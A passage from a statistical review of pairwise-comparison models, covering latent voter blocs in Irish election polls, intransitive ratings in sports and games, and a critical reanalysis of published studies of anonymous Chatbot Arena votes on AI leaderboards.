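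A poll of Irish voters raises the same question. Gormley and Murphy (2008), in *A mixture of experts model for rank data*, analysed the preferences of 1,083 people a month before the 1997 presidential election, which had five candidates. In their model the classes are hidden, but a voter's chance of belonging to each one depends on recorded traits. The BIC favoured four voting blocs, with age and satisfaction with the government as the relevant traits:

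- the largest bloc backed Mary McAleese, the governing party's candidate;
- a conservative bloc backed McAleese and Rosemary Scallon;
- a bloc for Mary Banotti, the main opposition candidate, attracted people who were dissatisfied with the government;
- the smallest bloc, mostly younger voters, backed Adi Roche.

In the election, McAleese won 45% of first preferences, Banotti 29%, Scallon 14%, Roche 7% and Derek Nally 5%. This pooled order does not show that Roche had recently been the favourite of a distinct group of younger voters.

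When Gormley and Murphy used preferences without traits, they found one bloc that resembled the McAleese bloc and a "noise" class in which every candidate had equal support. The noise class had absorbed the conservative bloc and part of the Banotti bloc. A class that seems to contain people without preferences can therefore contain several minorities whose preferences cancel out.

The number of blocs also depends on where the traits enter the model. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) compares the best versions for this poll. These have four blocs if traits affect only which bloc a voter belongs to, three if traits also affect the scores within a bloc, three if the model has no traits, and one if traits affect only the scores. The four-bloc version has the best BIC, but Gormley and Murphy acknowledge that the usual mathematical justification for BIC doesn't strictly apply to mixture models.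 They also report that the election fits a model without blocs, in which voters and candidates have positions in a continuous space of one or two dimensions.

### What each approach needs and can miss

| Approach | What the data must record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trait formula | Traits of each rater | Differences unrelated to those traits; combinations of traits that the analyst didn't include |
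| Tree | Traits of each rater | Differences unrelated to those traits; small groups; gradual changes, which become steps |
| Random effects | Which votes came from the same rater | Separate camps, if the analyst assumes a single bell curve |
| Latent classes | Which votes came from the same rater | Small groups, which may merge with others; variation within a class |

A trait formula or a tree can predict a new person's choices from their traits alone. A latent-class model without traits needs some of that person's votes first, and until it has them, it can predict only the pooled win rates.

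Predicting new votes would be a good test of whether the groups are real, but neither Strobl and colleagues nor Francis and colleagues report such a test. Language skills matter in all three analyses of the Vienna data, but these analyses use the same 303 students. Choulakian compares methods on one set of rankings from the German survey.

An exit poll from the Irish election is the closest thing to a check on new data. Gormley and Murphy's earlier analysis of that poll again found blocs for McAleese and Banotti, but the blocs were otherwise very different, and the one for Roche had disappeared because her support had collapsed during the campaign. The Roche bloc may have been real in the first poll, but it didn't last a month, and surveying each person once can't show how long a preference will last.

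## Sports results and contests that no single rating explains

In sport the rules decide who wins, so no rater is involved. Results can still differ systematically, because one player is better on clay and another on grass, or because a team's style works against some opponents but not others. Sports statisticians have several ways to model results without assuming a single rating for each competitor, and they can test them on contests between the same opponents.

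### Playing conditions in place of raters

Suppose A beats B in 80% of their tennis matches on clay and 30% on grass, and they play 60% of their matches on clay. A's overall win rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%. In general, if a pair plays a share $q_c$ of its matches in condition $c$, and each condition has its own Bradley-Terry scores, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_c q_c\, \sigma(u_{ic} - u_{jc})$$

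This is the formula for the pooled votes of hidden groups of raters, with surfaces in place of groups. It can also produce a cycle, for example when three players meet equally often on three surfaces and the better player on the day's surface always wins. From best to worst, the players rank A, B, C on clay, B, C, A on grass, and C, A, B on hard courts. A then beats B on two of the three surfaces, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Three equal groups of raters with these rankings would produce the same win rates of 67%.

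The parallel is limited because the surface of a tennis match is known, while an anonymous voter's group is not. The same two players may also meet several times on clay, which gives evidence like that from a second vote by the same rater, although players age and get injured between matches. Players also choose their tournaments, so the shares $q_c$ can differ from pair to pair, whereas a website that draws its pairs at random shows each pair to roughly the same mix of people.

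Athletes know whom they are facing and can adapt. In a blind chatbot battle, each model generates its first answer without access to the other's, so it can't adapt to the other's weaknesses. A cycle in such votes has to come from the raters, the prompts or the way people compare two answers.

Two raters who prefer different answers can both be right about their own preferences, unlike two spectators who disagree about who won a match, which is a matter of fact. A tennis federation has to decide how much clay-court results should count in its rankings, but court surfaces, unlike raters, have no interests to weigh.

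### Ratings that change with the conditions

The most direct remedy is a separate score for each player on each surface $s$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \text{ on } s) = \sigma(u_{is} - u_{js})$$

Using a separate list of scores for each surface removes the three-surface cycle, because a single list fits the results within each surface. However, this requires three times as many scores, each based on fewer matches.

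A rating model can account for home advantage with one extra number, $\gamma$. If $r_i$ is the skill of the home team and $r_k$ that of the visitors, the home team wins with probability $\sigma(r_i - r_k + \gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, a team beats an equal opponent 55% of the time at home. Arena uses the same kind of term to correct for voters who favour the answer on the left. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2023) also suggests a version in which each team has its own $\gamma_i$.

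### Extra dimensions that allow cycles

Some cycles remain when the conditions are constant. In rock-paper-scissors, the outcome depends on how the two choices interact. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, prove that a list of Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win rates only if the log-odds cancel out around every circle of three competitors. With $\ell_{AB}$ for the log-odds of A against B, this means

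$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0$$

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The log-odds of each win are 0.85, so they sum to 2.54 around the cycle, whereas under a Bradley-Terry model they would sum to zero. If each pair plays equally often, fitting that model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo gives each competitor a rating $r$ and, in the simplest version, two further numbers $a$ and $b$:

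$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j + a_i b_j - b_i a_j)$$

The added term changes sign when $i$ and $j$ swap places, so the two win probabilities still sum to 1. The model fits the 70% cycle if A, B and C have equal ratings and their points $(a, b)$ lie a third of a turn apart on a circle of radius 0.99. The added term is then $0.99^2 \times \sin 120° = 0.85$ for each step round the cycle, which gives a win probability of 70%.

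The blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims proposed in 2016, has a more intuitive reading. Each competitor has a "blade" $b_i$ for attack and a "chest" $c_i$ for vulnerability, and the log-odds of $i$ against $j$ are

$$r_i - r_j + b_i \cdot c_j - b_j \cdot c_i$$

If blade and chest are single numbers, this is the same formula as the simplest multidimensional Elo. Longer lists of numbers can describe more complicated cycles.

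Balduzzi and colleagues tried both kinds of rating on a real cycle that earlier research had found among three Go programs. Two were variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using its value network, which evaluates positions, and the other its policy network, which suggests moves. The third was an older program, Zen. The team fitted the ratings to eight programs.

| Result | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
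|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant beats policy variant | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy variant beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value variant | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Multidimensional Elo predicts the right one in all three, but it uses 24 numbers to describe 28 win rates, so a close fit is weak evidence for the model.

*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) notes that multidimensional Elo approximates the results more accurately but does not by itself provide a way to rate competitors. When the extra terms are large, the competitor with the higher $r$ may be less likely to win.

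### Baseball teams and their awkward opponents

Spearing and colleagues group pairs of teams. Their model adds a term for each pairing to the difference in skill:

$$P(i \text{ beats } k) = \sigma(r_i - r_k + \theta_{ik}), \qquad \theta_{ki} = -\theta_{ik}$$

A positive $\theta_{ik}$ means that team $i$ does better against team $k$ than their skills suggest. With 15 teams there are 105 pairings, each with one win rate, but the formula has 119 unknowns (105 values of $\theta$ and 14 free skills), so even unlimited games would not identify them all. Spearing and colleagues prove that fixing 14 values of $\theta$ is enough, provided that those pairings link all the teams, and they set $\theta$ to zero for every pairing that includes one reference team.

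That leaves as many unknowns as win rates, so the model would fit every lucky streak. To prevent this, it sorts the pairings into a few levels. With $K$ levels, $\theta$ can be zero, one of $K$ positive values, or one of their negatives. The model also sorts the teams into a limited number of skill levels, so two teams can have equal skill. If $K$ is zero, no pairing gets an adjustment and only the Bradley-Terry formula is left.

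Spearing and colleagues estimate the number of levels together with the model's other parameters. Under their prior distributions, the expected number of levels is about two for intransitivity and about seven for free skill levels. A reversible-jump Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm then moves at random among models of different sizes. Some steps change the levels' values or move a team or pairing to another level. Others split a level, merge two, or add or delete an empty one. The share of time the algorithm spends on each model is an estimate of that model's probability, given the data and the priors.

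The data are American League baseball results from 2010 to 2018. The league had 14 teams up to 2012 and 15 afterwards. Teams in the same division met about 20 times a season, and others about five to seven times. For the 2018 season, the evidence favoured a single intransitivity level. The plain Bradley-Terry model had a 14% probability before the data and an estimated probability of zero after.

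The largest effect that Spearing and colleagues single out for that season was Baltimore's record against Tampa Bay. Baltimore ranked lower but won 11 of their 19 games. Its estimated log-odds of beating Tampa Bay were 0.78 higher than in a Bradley-Terry fit (95% interval 0.36 to 1.22), so its odds were about twice what its overall record implied.

This pairing also affected the ranking. Bradley-Terry placed Tampa Bay sixth, partly because it played Baltimore far more often than Kansas City, a team it did well against. Spearing and colleagues rank teams by their average estimated win rate against every other team, counting each opponent once. This average is the Borda score again, and it puts Tampa Bay fifth.

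Among 105 pairings, a few lopsided records will arise by luck, so the model also has to predict games it has not seen. Spearing and colleagues fitted four models to a random 70% of each season's games and tested them on the other 30%, repeating this 100 times. The alternatives to their model included the blade-chest model and the majority vote model, which gives each team three skills and awards the game to the team that wins on at least two.

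They scored each model by the average logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual result, compared with a coin toss. The table averages their figures over the nine seasons. The last column converts each average gain over the coin toss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the actual results.

| Model | Mean gain over a coin toss (× 1,000) | Range over seasons | Typical probability of the actual result |
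|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of pairings | 47 | 34–73 | 52.4% |
| Majority vote | 22 | 9–51 | 51.1% |
| Blade-chest | 21 | 9–48 | 51.1% |
| Bradley-Terry | 17 | 5–46 | 50.9% |

All four models predict baseball games at close to chance, but the model with levels of pairings performed best in every season, and its total gain was 2.8 times that of Bradley-Terry. Its lead was largest in 2013, when skills varied almost three times as much in the Bradley-Terry model. This suggests that the Bradley-Terry skill estimates were spread too widely because they included effects of particular pairings.

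The test's random split is a weakness because baseball teams usually play each other on consecutive days, so some games of a series end up in the training data and others in the test data. Part of the gain could therefore reflect temporary form or injuries. Predicting later games from earlier ones would better test whether the advantages last. The models also ignore home advantage, but this matters less because after 2011 no pair played more than 57% of its games at one team's ground.

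### Tiers of tennis players

Santi and Friel (2025), in *The Bradley-Terry Stochastic Block Model*, group the competitors themselves. Every player belongs to a tier, and all players in a tier have the same strength. If $x_i$ is player $i$'s tier and $\lambda$ a tier's strength, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda_{x_i}}{\lambda_{x_i} + \lambda_{x_j}}$$

Two players in the same tier each have a 50% chance of beating the other. The algorithm goes through the players one at a time and reassigns each to an existing tier or a new one, based on the player's results and a prior that favours few tiers.

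Santi and Friel applied this to 23 seasons of men's professional tennis, from 2000/01 to 2022/23, with 105 players in each. The most probable number of tiers was three or four in every season. For 2017/18, three tiers had a probability of 26%, four had 32% and five had 22%. In their summary of that season, Rafael Nadal and Roger Federer are alone in the top tier. The top tier shrank sharply from 2006, when a few players began to dominate, and grew again after 2018.

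The tiers predicted held-out results better than individual Bradley-Terry scores did in all 23 seasons. The median gain was about 23 points of total log-probability, with a typical standard error of 12. Most pairs of players never meet in a season, so 105 separate strengths are hard to estimate, and sharing strengths reduces the error.

Santi and Friel acknowledge that their model puts everyone on one scale and ignores surfaces. If two players each win 80% of their matches against the other on their own favourite surface, and play half their matches on each, they each win 50% overall. They would look evenly matched and could share a tier. The 60% puzzle therefore also arises at 50%, and a shared tier does not resolve it.

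### Wrong odds and wrong order

A Bradley-Terry fit can fail even when the competitors have a clear order. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) call a game transitive if its win rates contain no cycle. It is additive if, in addition, the log-odds of A beating C always equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C. Transitivity is enough to order the competitors, but Elo also requires additivity.

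They illustrate the difference with three players. Player 1 beats each of the others with probability $\gamma$, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability $\delta$. Both probabilities are above one half, so the order is 1, 2, 3. Here are two cases with $\gamma = 60\%$, together with the win rates from a Bradley-Terry fit to equally common pairings:

| Pairing | Actual, δ = 70% | Fitted | Actual, δ = 90% | Fitted |
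|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 beats 2 | 60% | 53% | 60% | 46% |
| 1 beats 3 | 60% | 67% | 60% | 74% |
| 2 beats 3 | 70% | 63% | 90% | 76% |

The fit gets the odds wrong for every pairing in both cases. With $\delta = 70\%$ it still ranks the players correctly, but with $\delta = 90\%$ it puts player 2 above player 1, even though player 1 beats player 2 more often than not. The fitted order is the Borda order, and player 1's win rates add up to $2\gamma$ while player 2's add up to $1 - \gamma + \delta$, so the fit reverses them exactly when $\delta > 3\gamma - 1$. The earlier example of a majority winner in second place, with a 51–49 split of raters, is the case $\gamma = 0.51$ and $\delta = 1$.

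A stronger kind of transitivity keeps the fitted order correct. For it to hold, Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, require a ranking in which every competitor does at least as well against a lower-ranked opponent as against a higher-ranked one. As in the theorem about average utility, the higher-ranked of two competitors then can't have the lower Borda score. The fitted odds may still be badly wrong. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of stochastically transitive win rates that Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models fit poorly. The polarised six-option population is a simple example of a correct fitted order when the win rates break the chain rule.

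Bertrand and colleagues' remedy for transitive games is to give each player a strength $s$ and a positive consistency $v$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(v_i v_j (s_i - s_j)\big)$$

The stronger player is always the favourite, and consistency determines by how much. Consistent players reliably beat weaker opponents and lose to stronger ones. In the case with $\delta = 90\%$, strengths of 2, 1 and 0 with consistencies of 0.19, 2.1 and 1.05 reproduce all three win rates and the right order. If the model allows negative values of $v$, it can also describe cycles.

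### How often real contests are cyclic

Most real games have both transitive and cyclic parts, according to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023). Measuring the cyclic part is difficult because noise creates cycles too. If three players are equally good and each pair plays an odd number of games, the head-to-head results form a cycle a quarter of the time.

Bertrand and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of players who had met often. In chess games between strong players on the website Lichess, they found a fully transitive pattern among pairs with more than 80 games. In the strategy video game StarCraft II, the pattern was less transitive than in chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

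Lee and Chen tested the predictions of a model that places no order on the competitors and limits the overall complexity of the table of log-odds, so it can represent many weak match-up effects as well as a few strong ones. In StarCraft II, with 1,958 professional players, it predicted 76.6% of held-out results correctly, compared with 71.3% for Bradley-Terry. In men's tennis from 2000 to 2018, it scored 65.2% and Bradley-Terry 65.8%, though neither model included the court surface. They suggest that StarCraft players can choose among many kinds of units and strategies, while tennis professionals have to be good at everything because opponents quickly exploit a weakness.

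They also estimate that 70% of all triplets of StarCraft players violate stochastic transitivity. Their definition counts as violations both cycles and some triplets with a clear order, like the 60–60–90 example. If the three win rates in a triplet were independent random numbers, 75% of triplets would violate the definition but only 25% would be cycles. The figure is therefore compatible with Bertrand and colleagues' finding that the game is largely transitive.

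### Grouping contests, competitors or judges

These methods differ from the latent-class models of psychometrics in what they group, and so in what they need to know about each result.

| Method | What it groups | Usable with anonymous votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by condition | Contests | Yes, if the data record the condition, such as the language of a prompt |
| Stochastic block model | Competitors | Yes |
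| Levels of intransitivity | Pairs of competitors | Yes, but the computation is slow with many competitors |
| Blade-chest, multidimensional Elo | Nothing; each competitor gets extra numbers | Yes |
| Latent classes | Judges | Only under strong assumptions, unless the data link each judge's votes |

Only data can show whether the intransitive models predict votes on chatbots better than Bradley-Terry. Even if they do, the better predictions would not reveal groups of raters. The models for competitors and pairs use only the win rate of each pair, so they must give the same result for any two populations with the same win rates, including the polarised and mixed populations that Haghtalab and colleagues constructed.

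Lee and Chen point out that raters' votes depend on who is voting as well as on the two items, and propose extending their model with a variable for each rater's reliability. This variable describes how noisy a rater is. The model would also need scores that vary between raters to represent reliable raters who want different things, and estimating those scores would require data on which votes came from the same person.

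## Analyses of anonymous votes on AI leaderboards

Arena has published several logs of its votes, and researchers have searched them for signs that users disagree. The logs record the two models and the result, and some also include the prompt, but the newest release has no identifier for voters. A pattern in these logs is evidence of disagreement only if it differs from what would appear if all users shared one set of scores for the models and their votes varied only by random noise. Most of the striking findings are close to that baseline, and the one that clearly differs from it has several possible causes.

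### Votes that cancel out

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analyse 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties from Arena's 2025 release. The votes cover 52 models and 116 languages. Part of their case against the global ranking is that most votes cancel, meaning that for each vote for A over B there is another for B over A. If A wins a share $p$ of the votes on a pair, the cancelled share is

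$$2\min(p,\ 1-p)$$

The paper's introduction gives the cancelled share of decisive votes in the whole log as 72.28%, using the definition above, while the abstract gives "nearly two-thirds" without a definition. Including ties in the total doesn't explain the difference, since that would lower the share to 59%. The 72.28% figure is preferable because it is defined. It corresponds to an average split of 64–36, or a gap of about 99 Elo points.

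Votes can cancel on this scale even when raters don't disagree systematically. If every rater has a 55% chance of choosing A over B, about 45% of the votes go to B and cancel another 45% that go to A, so about 90% of votes cancel. The same share would cancel if 55% of raters always chose A and the rest always chose B, because the share depends only on the win rates.

The spread of the fitted scores helps us judge whether 72% is higher than we should expect. The global scores range from 867 to 1144, and those listed in the paper suggest a standard deviation of about 70 points. The last column of this table gives a rough calculation of what we would see if all raters shared the same scores, with this spread. It assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, that all pairs are equally common and that 18% of votes are ties, as in the log.

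| Share of decisive votes | Reported | Shared scores plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that cancel | 72% | 74% |
| Votes whose winner had at least a 70% chance under the global ranking | 10% | 11% |
| Votes whose winner had at least a 65% chance under the global ranking | 21% | 21% |

Moondra and colleagues treat the low figures in the last two rows as a failure of the global ranking. But a model needs a 147-point lead to have a 70% chance of winning a vote, and few pairs of models are that far apart. All three reported figures are about what we would expect if all raters shared one scale and the models were close in quality.

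The abstract also states that win probabilities within the top 50 models never exceed 53%. That figure is based on scores from Arena's website, where the top 50 spanned about 50 points in May 2026. A 50-point gap corresponds to a 57% win probability on the base-10 scale in the paper's main formula, and the 53% results from using natural logarithms instead. In the paper's own fit, the first and 50th models are 268 points apart, which gives the first an 82% chance of beating the 50th.

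### Score spreads within languages

Moondra and colleagues also fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each language, language family, task and combination of these with at least 50 votes. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was far wider within languages than in the global ranking (by two orders of magnitude, according to the abstract). Each language's ranking also gave higher probabilities to the winners of votes in that language than the global ranking did. They conclude that the apparent noise in the global data is a mixture of "coherent but conflicting subpopulations".

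Small samples widen the spread by themselves. A model with $m$ votes against similar opponents has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{m}$ in log-odds, or $347/\sqrt{m}$ Elo points. Among 52 estimates with errors of this size, the highest and lowest are typically about 4.5 standard errors apart. This gives the spread we should expect when all 52 models are equally good and nobody disagrees:

| Votes in the group | Votes per model | Standard error of a score | Gap between highest and lowest score |
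|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3,846 | 6 points | 25 points |
| 10,000 | 385 | 18 points | 80 points |
| 1,000 | 38 | 56 points | 250 points |
| 50 | 2 | no reliable value | can be unlimited |

The fit in the last row has 51 free score gaps but only 50 votes. A model that has won both of its votes has no finite best-fitting score, because raising the score always improves the fit. Its published score then depends on when the software stops or on any penalty for extreme values, so spreads of thousands of points are unsurprising in the smallest groups.

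The pattern across groups also fits this explanation. The rankings for the ten task categories, which are large, spread about as little as the global ranking. Dividing the votes by language produces many small groups, and dividing them by both language and task produces even smaller ones.

As a control, the paper compares the language groups with random groups and with groups of votes from the same hour. Both kinds of control group have much narrower spreads. This would be good evidence that language matters if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but the paper doesn't give their sizes. A stricter control would shuffle the language labels among votes on the same pair of models. This would keep each group's size and mix of pairs but remove any link between language and result.

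Moondra and colleagues score each ranking on the same votes they used to fit it, so the better fit within languages may not carry over to new votes. A ranking with 51 free gaps between scores can match almost any 50 votes. Testing whether a Thai ranking predicts Thai votes better than the global ranking does would require votes left out of the fit.

One of their analyses avoids both problems by applying the same global ranking to every language with at least 100 votes. For each language, it measures the share of votes in which the ranking gives the winner at least a 55% chance of winning. This share varied between languages, and the number of votes in a language explained little of the variation. Some of the variation must still be random, since a share estimated from 100 votes has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

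Changes in rank need the same caution. The top five models in the global ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average across the language families. Grok 4 ranked third overall but last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. The top 15 models lie within 108 points of one another, about one every 7 points, so an error of 56 points can move a model past eight others. Grok 4 was released on 9 July 2025, near the end of the period the log covers, and probably had few votes in those languages.

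Some models within a group are ranked against each other without direct evidence. On Italian creative-writing prompts, some votes put a Llama model above a GPT model and others put OpenAI's o3 above an Amazon model, but nobody compared a model from the first pair with one from the second. The fit still ranked all four in a single order.

### Five rankings that cover 96% of votes

Moondra and colleagues propose a small portfolio of rankings as an alternative to the global ranking. A ranking covers a vote with margin $\lambda$ if it gives the actual winner a probability of at least $1-\lambda$. A portfolio covers a vote if at least one of its rankings does. They aim to find the smallest portfolio that covers a target share of the votes, such as 95%.

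The 389 candidate rankings are the global ranking and the rankings for the groups. A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the ranking that covers the most still-uncovered votes, and stops when it reaches the coverage target. The resulting portfolio can be larger than the smallest possible one, by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of votes. A second method, an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every ranking and every vote, minimises the number of rankings. It is slower but often finds a smaller portfolio.

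With $\lambda = 0.35$, five rankings cover 96% of votes, while the global ranking covers 21%. The greedy algorithm picked the rankings for Thai, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese maths, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge. Moondra and colleagues infer that most users belong to one of five "preference clusters".

Five random rankings would do as well. Suppose each ranking has its models in random order and far enough apart to give a confident prediction for nearly every pair. Each then predicts the right winner half of the time, and at least one of the five is right with probability

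$$1 - \left(\tfrac12\right)^5 = 97\%$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, where a ranking only has to place the winner above the loser to cover a vote, the integer program needed four rankings to cover 95% of votes. Four random rankings would cover 94%. Two can be enough, because a ranking and its reverse together cover every vote.

Coverage is easy to achieve because it is judged after the vote is known, and any ranking in the portfolio that favours the winner counts. A ranking for Arabic code can therefore cover an English speaker's vote on a poem. Assigning voters to clusters would require either a way to choose the right ranking before seeing the vote or several votes from the same person that all fit one ranking. The log doesn't identify voters, so Moondra and colleagues treat each vote as coming from a separate user, and they acknowledge that they can't separate differences between users from noise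 within users.

They also build portfolios of models. For each vote, they weight the 389 rankings by the probability each assigns to the result, then use the weighted rankings to estimate how likely every other model was to match or beat the winner. A model covers the vote if this probability is at least 80%. Six models from the integer program's list cover 39% of votes, and six from the greedy list cover 61%, while the top six of the global ranking cover 21%. One vote is weak evidence of a person's opinion of 50 other models, so these figures depend mostly on the small-group rankings and are affected by their exaggerated spreads.

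### Rankings for individual users

An older Arena release, with 20 models and 13,383 users, does have a code for each user. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used it to compute a separate ranking for each of the 115 users with at least 25 votes, then compared each ranking with the global one, using only the models that user had voted on. The average rank correlation was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo updates. The paper concludes that the global leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

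The users submitted 59 different prompts on average. A user with 59 votes has about six per model, so each model's score has a standard error of at least 0.8 in log-odds, or about 140 Elo points. For a user with 25 votes, the standard error is at least about 220 points.

Suppose that all 115 users share one ranking. If the true scores have a standard deviation of $s$ and a user's estimates have a standard error of $e$, the user's scores correlate with the true ones at about

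$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

| Votes by the user | Expected correlation if s is 100 points | Expected correlation if s is 140 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 59 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

Noise alone would therefore lower the average correlation to between 0.4 and 0.7. The Elo result of 0.43 is near the bottom of that range, so personal taste may have played some part, but noise alone could explain the result. Elo ratings from so few votes are also rough because they depend on the order of the votes.

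The Bradley-Terry correlation of 0.04 is too low for this explanation, or for one based on taste. Both methods use the same votes, so users with unusual preferences should lower both correlations. A fault or instability in the individual fits seems more likely than the suggestion by Gârbacea and colleagues that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences. Many models must have won or lost all of the few battles that a given user judged, and so have no finite score for that user.

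Their significance tests compare the correlations with zero, not with the values that a shared ranking would produce. The average Bradley-Terry correlation does not differ significantly from zero. This could mean that users' rankings are unrelated to the global one, or that a few dozen votes are too few to rank 20 models.

A better test would split each user's votes at random into two halves, rank the models from each half, and check whether the halves agree more with each other than with another user's votes. The test would need many users because, with 59 votes and $s = 100$, two halves from someone with perfectly stable preferences would correlate at only about 0.2.

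Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict users' scores from the topics and writing style of their prompts. Their prediction error was 35% lower for Elo scores, and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry scores, than when they predicted the average for everyone. They trained on 97 users with 778 features each, tested on 18 users, and chose the design of the neural networks by their error on the same 18, so the true improvement is probably smaller. Any remaining improvement could also reflect differences in what people ask about, not in what kind of answer they like. For example, one user asked mostly about history and government, while another covered more than 20 topics.

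### Related models and lopsided votes

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a clearer departure from a single list of scores. Their main log has 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They added a multiplier to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the log-odds of model $i$ against model $j$ are

$$k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)$$

The multiplier is 1 for pairs of unrelated models. Three kinds of related pairs each have their own multiplier: versions of one model, sizes of one generation, and other models from the same developer. Bakshi and colleagues assigned these relations from public names and documentation before using any votes, so they had to estimate only three extra numbers, whereas a separate multiplier for every pair would have fitted any set of votes.

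They also ran a check that doesn't use the multipliers. For each pair of models, they compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by both models' results against shared opponents. If the chain rule holds, the direct log-odds plotted against the implied ones have a slope of 1.

| Relation | Pairs | Multiplier (95% interval) | Slope of direct on implied log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
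| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.28 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.23 |
| Same developer | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.10 |
| Unrelated | 2,465 | 1 (by definition) | 0.99 |

Llama 3 70B, for instance, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models implied a win rate of only 60.3%. The size of the effect depends on how the analyst treats ties, which are more common between related models. Counting ties as half wins, as Arena does, lowers the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.19. A smaller log from 2025 gives multipliers of 1.15 to 1.24, with wider intervals.

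Differences in raters' tastes could cause this. Suppose two related models share a style that half of the raters like and half dislike. The better model has a base score of 0.3, the weaker one −0.3 and an unrelated competitor 0. Both related models score 1.2 higher with raters who like the style and 1.2 lower with those who don't. The better model then beats the competitor in 55.3% of pooled votes and the weaker one does so in 44.7%, so the chain rule predicts that the better model beats its relative 60.5% of the time. But when the two related models are compared directly, their shared style cancels out, so the score gap is 0.6 for every rater and the better model wins 64.6% of votes. These figures are almost the same as those for the two Llama models.

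The same calculation applies if the two halves are one rater's votes in different moods, or two halves of the prompts, if related models tend to do well on the same ones. Bakshi and colleagues describe the general case as correlated noise. If the random parts of a rater's impressions of two related models have correlation $\rho$, and those of unrelated models have none, the multiplier is about $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. Bakshi and colleagues state that Arena's votes can't be used to distinguish differences between voters from similarity within a single vote.

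An experiment with AI judges shows that multipliers above 1 can arise without disagreement between raters, because they also appeared when each was estimated from a single judge. Four language models each judged answers from eight models to 200 Arena prompts, which gave 138,400 judgements in total. For versions of one model, the four judges' multipliers were 1.15, 1.18, 1.33 and 1.49, although the interval for the lowest included 1.

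The same experiment suggests that the prompts are one cause. When a third answer came from a model closely related to one of the first two, it took votes mainly from that model's answer, as the blue bus takes passengers from the red one. Pooled over prompts, the choices showed a clear shift of 0.10 in log-odds (interval 0.05 to 0.16). Within prompts, the shift fell to 0.03 and its interval included zero, though two of the four judges still showed the effect.

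Prompt topics alone don't explain the human votes, however. When Bakshi and colleagues grouped the prompts of the 2025 log into 20 topics and scored each model separately on each topic, the multipliers rose slightly instead of falling to 1. The topics are broad, so differences between prompts within a topic could still contribute.

Correcting the scores for the multipliers hardly changes the leaderboard. Models moved by 2 Elo points on average and 8 at most, and the rank correlation with the old order was 0.9999. About 89% of the votes compare unrelated models, and these votes follow the chain rule closely. The correction matters mainly to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one.

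Bakshi and colleagues also tested flexible models that can represent rock-paper-scissors cycles, using four extra parameters for each AI model, or more than 500 in total. On votes left out of the fit, these models reduced the average prediction error by at most 0.0002 log units per vote, and on pairs absent from the fitting data they did worse than plain Bradley-Terry. A correction with six extra parameters reduced the error by about 0.001, mostly because it predicted ties better. In the baseball data of Spearing and colleagues, adjusting for pairings reduced the error by about 0.03 compared with Bradley-Terry.

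The flexible models had to learn which pairs were unusual from the votes alone, while the six-number correction used the family relations from the start. There was also little to learn. Votes between related models are more lopsided than the scores imply, but the better model still usually wins more of the votes, so the effect isn't a cycle. For a typical gap between related models, a 10% correction to the log-odds changes the win rate by about one percentage point and improves the prediction by about 0.3 thousandths.

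Small gains from flexible models don't mean that raters agree, since even the polarised population of Haghtalab and colleagues produces no cycle.

### Two votes that change the leader

The order of a leaderboard can also depend on very few votes. In a log of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two is enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies these votes by estimating how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removing the votes that contribute most, and refitting the scores to confirm that the order has changed.

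The two votes were upsets in which one of the GPT-4 versions lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The paper is inconsistent about which version was originally first. An upset affects a score more than an expected result does because it is further from the ranking model's prediction, but for a leader with 3,000 votes, removing one such loss raises the score by only about a quarter of an Elo point. Two deletions can therefore change the order only if the top two models are almost exactly tied.

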